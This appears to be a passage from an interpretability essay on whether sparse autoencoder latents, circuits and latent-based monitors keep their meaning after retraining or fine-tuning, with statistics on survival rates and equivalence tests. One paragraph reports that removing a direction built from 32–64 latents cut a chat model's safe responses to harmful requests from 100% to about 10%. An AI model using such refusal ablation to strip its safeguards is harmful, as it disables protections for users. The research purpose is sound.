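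The choice of weighting mattered in an experiment by Suvorikova and colleagues. They trained five small dictionaries on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model of children's stories, and tested whether the dictionaries disagreed more on stories about family than on stories about animals. The difference was 15 standard errors with energy weights and 1.5 with equal weights. The larger difference doesn't make energy weighting the better choice, because the two weightings estimate different quantities.

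Weighting by energy can also hide losses among weak latents. In larger dictionaries for three other models, the strongest latents, which held half of the energy, accounted for only 16–29% of the disagreement between dictionaries. The weakest, which held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. An energy-weighted survival rate could be 90% even if every latent in that weak group were lost. Since no single weighting suits everyone, researchers should publish the plain count, any weighted rate, and pass rates by firing-rate group so that readers can apply their own weights.

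### The use decides the threshold

If 72% of latents survive, about 28 in every 100 labels in a feature catalogue no longer fit. That may be acceptable if readers treat labels as leads to follow up, but not if they count labels to describe what a model represents. At EleutherAI's lower cost per latent, writing new explanations for all 65,536 latents would cost about 57 dollars, so a team that only needs a usable catalogue has little reason to accept a poor survival rate.

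A high survival rate is not enough to show that two models have the same feature set, because it measures only how many of the source model's latents keep their meaning in the target. Even if every source latent survived, the target could have thousands of features that the source lacked. Researchers would also have to train a dictionary on the target and look for its latents in the source.

Circuits are more demanding. A circuit is a group of latents that together carry out some computation. If it has ten latents and each survives with probability 90%, the chance that all ten survive is

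$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

if they survive independently. At the 76% from the example, it is about 7%. For a 90% chance of keeping all ten, each would need a survival rate of about 99%. Latents in one circuit often respond to related text, so they may survive or fail together, and the chance could then be as high as 90% at the first rate. The average survival rate of a dictionary can't tell which is the case.

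The usual checks may also pass latents whose effects have changed. *How Small Can We Go?* removed each of 300 live latents where it fired and recorded the change in the model's next-token probabilities, then did the same with each latent's best match in several retrained dictionaries. Matching by activation and matching by effect gave the same result in 79–86% of cases. In a circuit of ten latents, the two criteria would disagree on about one or two.

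Connections between latents are even harder to transfer by matching latents one to one. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) transferred attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly latents influence one another, between Pythia-70M dictionaries trained with different seeds. The transferred graphs reproduced 25% of the original graphs' squared size when a single target latent represented each source latent, and 57% when up to 32 could represent it together.

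On the other hand, a circuit may work without all of its latents. In their study of refusal, Galichin and colleagues combined latents from the chat model into a single direction and removed it from the model's activations. With 64 latents, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%, as low as when they removed the true refusal direction. They found that 32 latents were enough to control refusal. If each of the 32 had an independent 90% chance of surviving, all of them would survive only 3% of the time, but losing a few might hardly matter. It is therefore better to test whether the whole circuit still works than to multiply survival rates.

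When a team uses a single latent as a monitor, the dictionary's survival rate is almost irrelevant, because even if 99% of latents survive, that one could be among the 1% that changed. A team that uses a latent labelled "requests for weapons" should test it on the target model with known examples. If it detects all of 300 independent requests, its miss rate is probably below 1%, because a latent that missed 1% would detect all 300 only 5% of the time. Checking for false alarms takes a much larger test. Even if the latent raises no alarms on 3,000 harmless messages, its false alarm rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 false alarms a day in a service that handles a million harmless messages daily.

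### Failing to find a change

Finding no statistically significant difference between the target and a control doesn't show that the features are the same, because a small study can miss a large change. If 36 of 40 latents pass in the target and 38 of 40 in the control, chance easily explains the gap, but the data are also compatible with a true loss of about 16 percentage points. Chen and colleagues ran no equivalence test in their study of fine-tuning reruns, so they don't claim that reinforcement learning left the model unchanged.

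An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the loss is at least as large as some margin, and supports a claim of sameness only if the data make such a loss unlikely. Suppose the team decides in advance that it can tolerate a loss of up to 5 points, and that 88% of latents pass in the target and 90% in the control. If d is the observed loss and SE its standard error, the team can claim equivalence at the 5% level when

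$$d + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < 0.05$$

| Latents in each sample | Upper limit on the loss | Ordinary test finds a difference | Equivalence test rules out a 5-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.3 points | No | No |
| 400 | 5.6 points | No | No |
| 1,600 | 3.8 points | No | Yes |
| 6,400 | 2.9 points | Yes | Yes |

With 400 latents, neither test is conclusive. With 6,400, both are, and together they show that the survival rate has fallen, but by less than the team cares about. Testing the same latents in the target and the control would usually reduce the number needed.

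The team has to set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, with 400 latents, it could choose a margin of 6 points after finding an upper limit of 5.6. The margin should depend on how the labels will be used, for example on how many additional wrong labels are acceptable in a catalogue. The team could also compare the loss with that from a familiar change, such as a new random seed. *How Small Can We Go?* studies the compression of stored activations before SAE training, and judges each method by whether it replaces fewer latents than a new seed does. That standard is reasonable for someone who was going to train a new dictionary anyway, but it is far too lenient for reused labels, because two seeds may share as few as 30% of their latents.

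Sampling more latents also doesn't remove variation between training runs. In Suvorikova and colleagues' comparison of story topics, which used five dictionaries, the standard error from random seeds was 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 from the choice of documents. An equivalence claim about a fine-tuning method, not just one pair of models, therefore needs an interval that accounts for variation between runs.

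### Is sameness a matter of degree?

One objection is that "the same feature set" doesn't need a cut-off, because features can be more or less alike. For example, suppose a latent for contracts splits into two latents in the target's dictionary, one for commercial contracts and one for employment contracts, each with half of the original energy. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the original then has a similarity of √(1/2), or 0.71, with each of the two. The original latent therefore survives at a cut-off of 0.7 but is lost at 0.8, although the two new latents together cover every firing. After an even split into three, the similarity is 0.58, and the original is lost at both cut-offs.

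(Their measure of activation similarity leaves out the subtraction of averages, which makes little difference for sparse latents.)

Their alternative treats a dictionary as one unit of weight, divided among its latents in proportion to energy. The method moves this weight to the latents of the other dictionary at the lowest total cost, where moving a unit of weight from latent j to latent k costs

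$$c_{jk} = 2\,(1-\rho_{jk})$$

and ρ is their activation similarity. The result shows what fraction of each latent's weight goes to each counterpart. Among the TinyStories dictionaries, one latent whose top tokens include "mom", "dad" and "my" sent 98.75% of its weight to a latent in another dictionary with the same top tokens. That weight made up only 55% of what the second latent received. So the second latent accounts for nearly all of the first, but the first accounts for only about half of the second. A yes-or-no match would lose this information.

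The objection is right about description, because researchers can plot the survival rate against every cut-off from 0.5 to 1 to see whether a result depends on choosing 0.7 or 0.8. But a graded measure still involves choices. Suvorikova and colleagues' results depend on the text, the similarity measure and a smoothing setting. At the strongest smoothing they tried, correcting for the difference the measure gives between each dictionary and itself reduced the measured difference between topics by about 75%. A graded score therefore needs a noise floor as much as a survival rate does.

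People also have to make either-or decisions, such as whether to keep the old labels or pay for new ones, and whether to rely on a monitor. A cut-off is useful for those decisions if it reflects how harmful a mistake would be, but it doesn't mark a point at which one feature turns into another.
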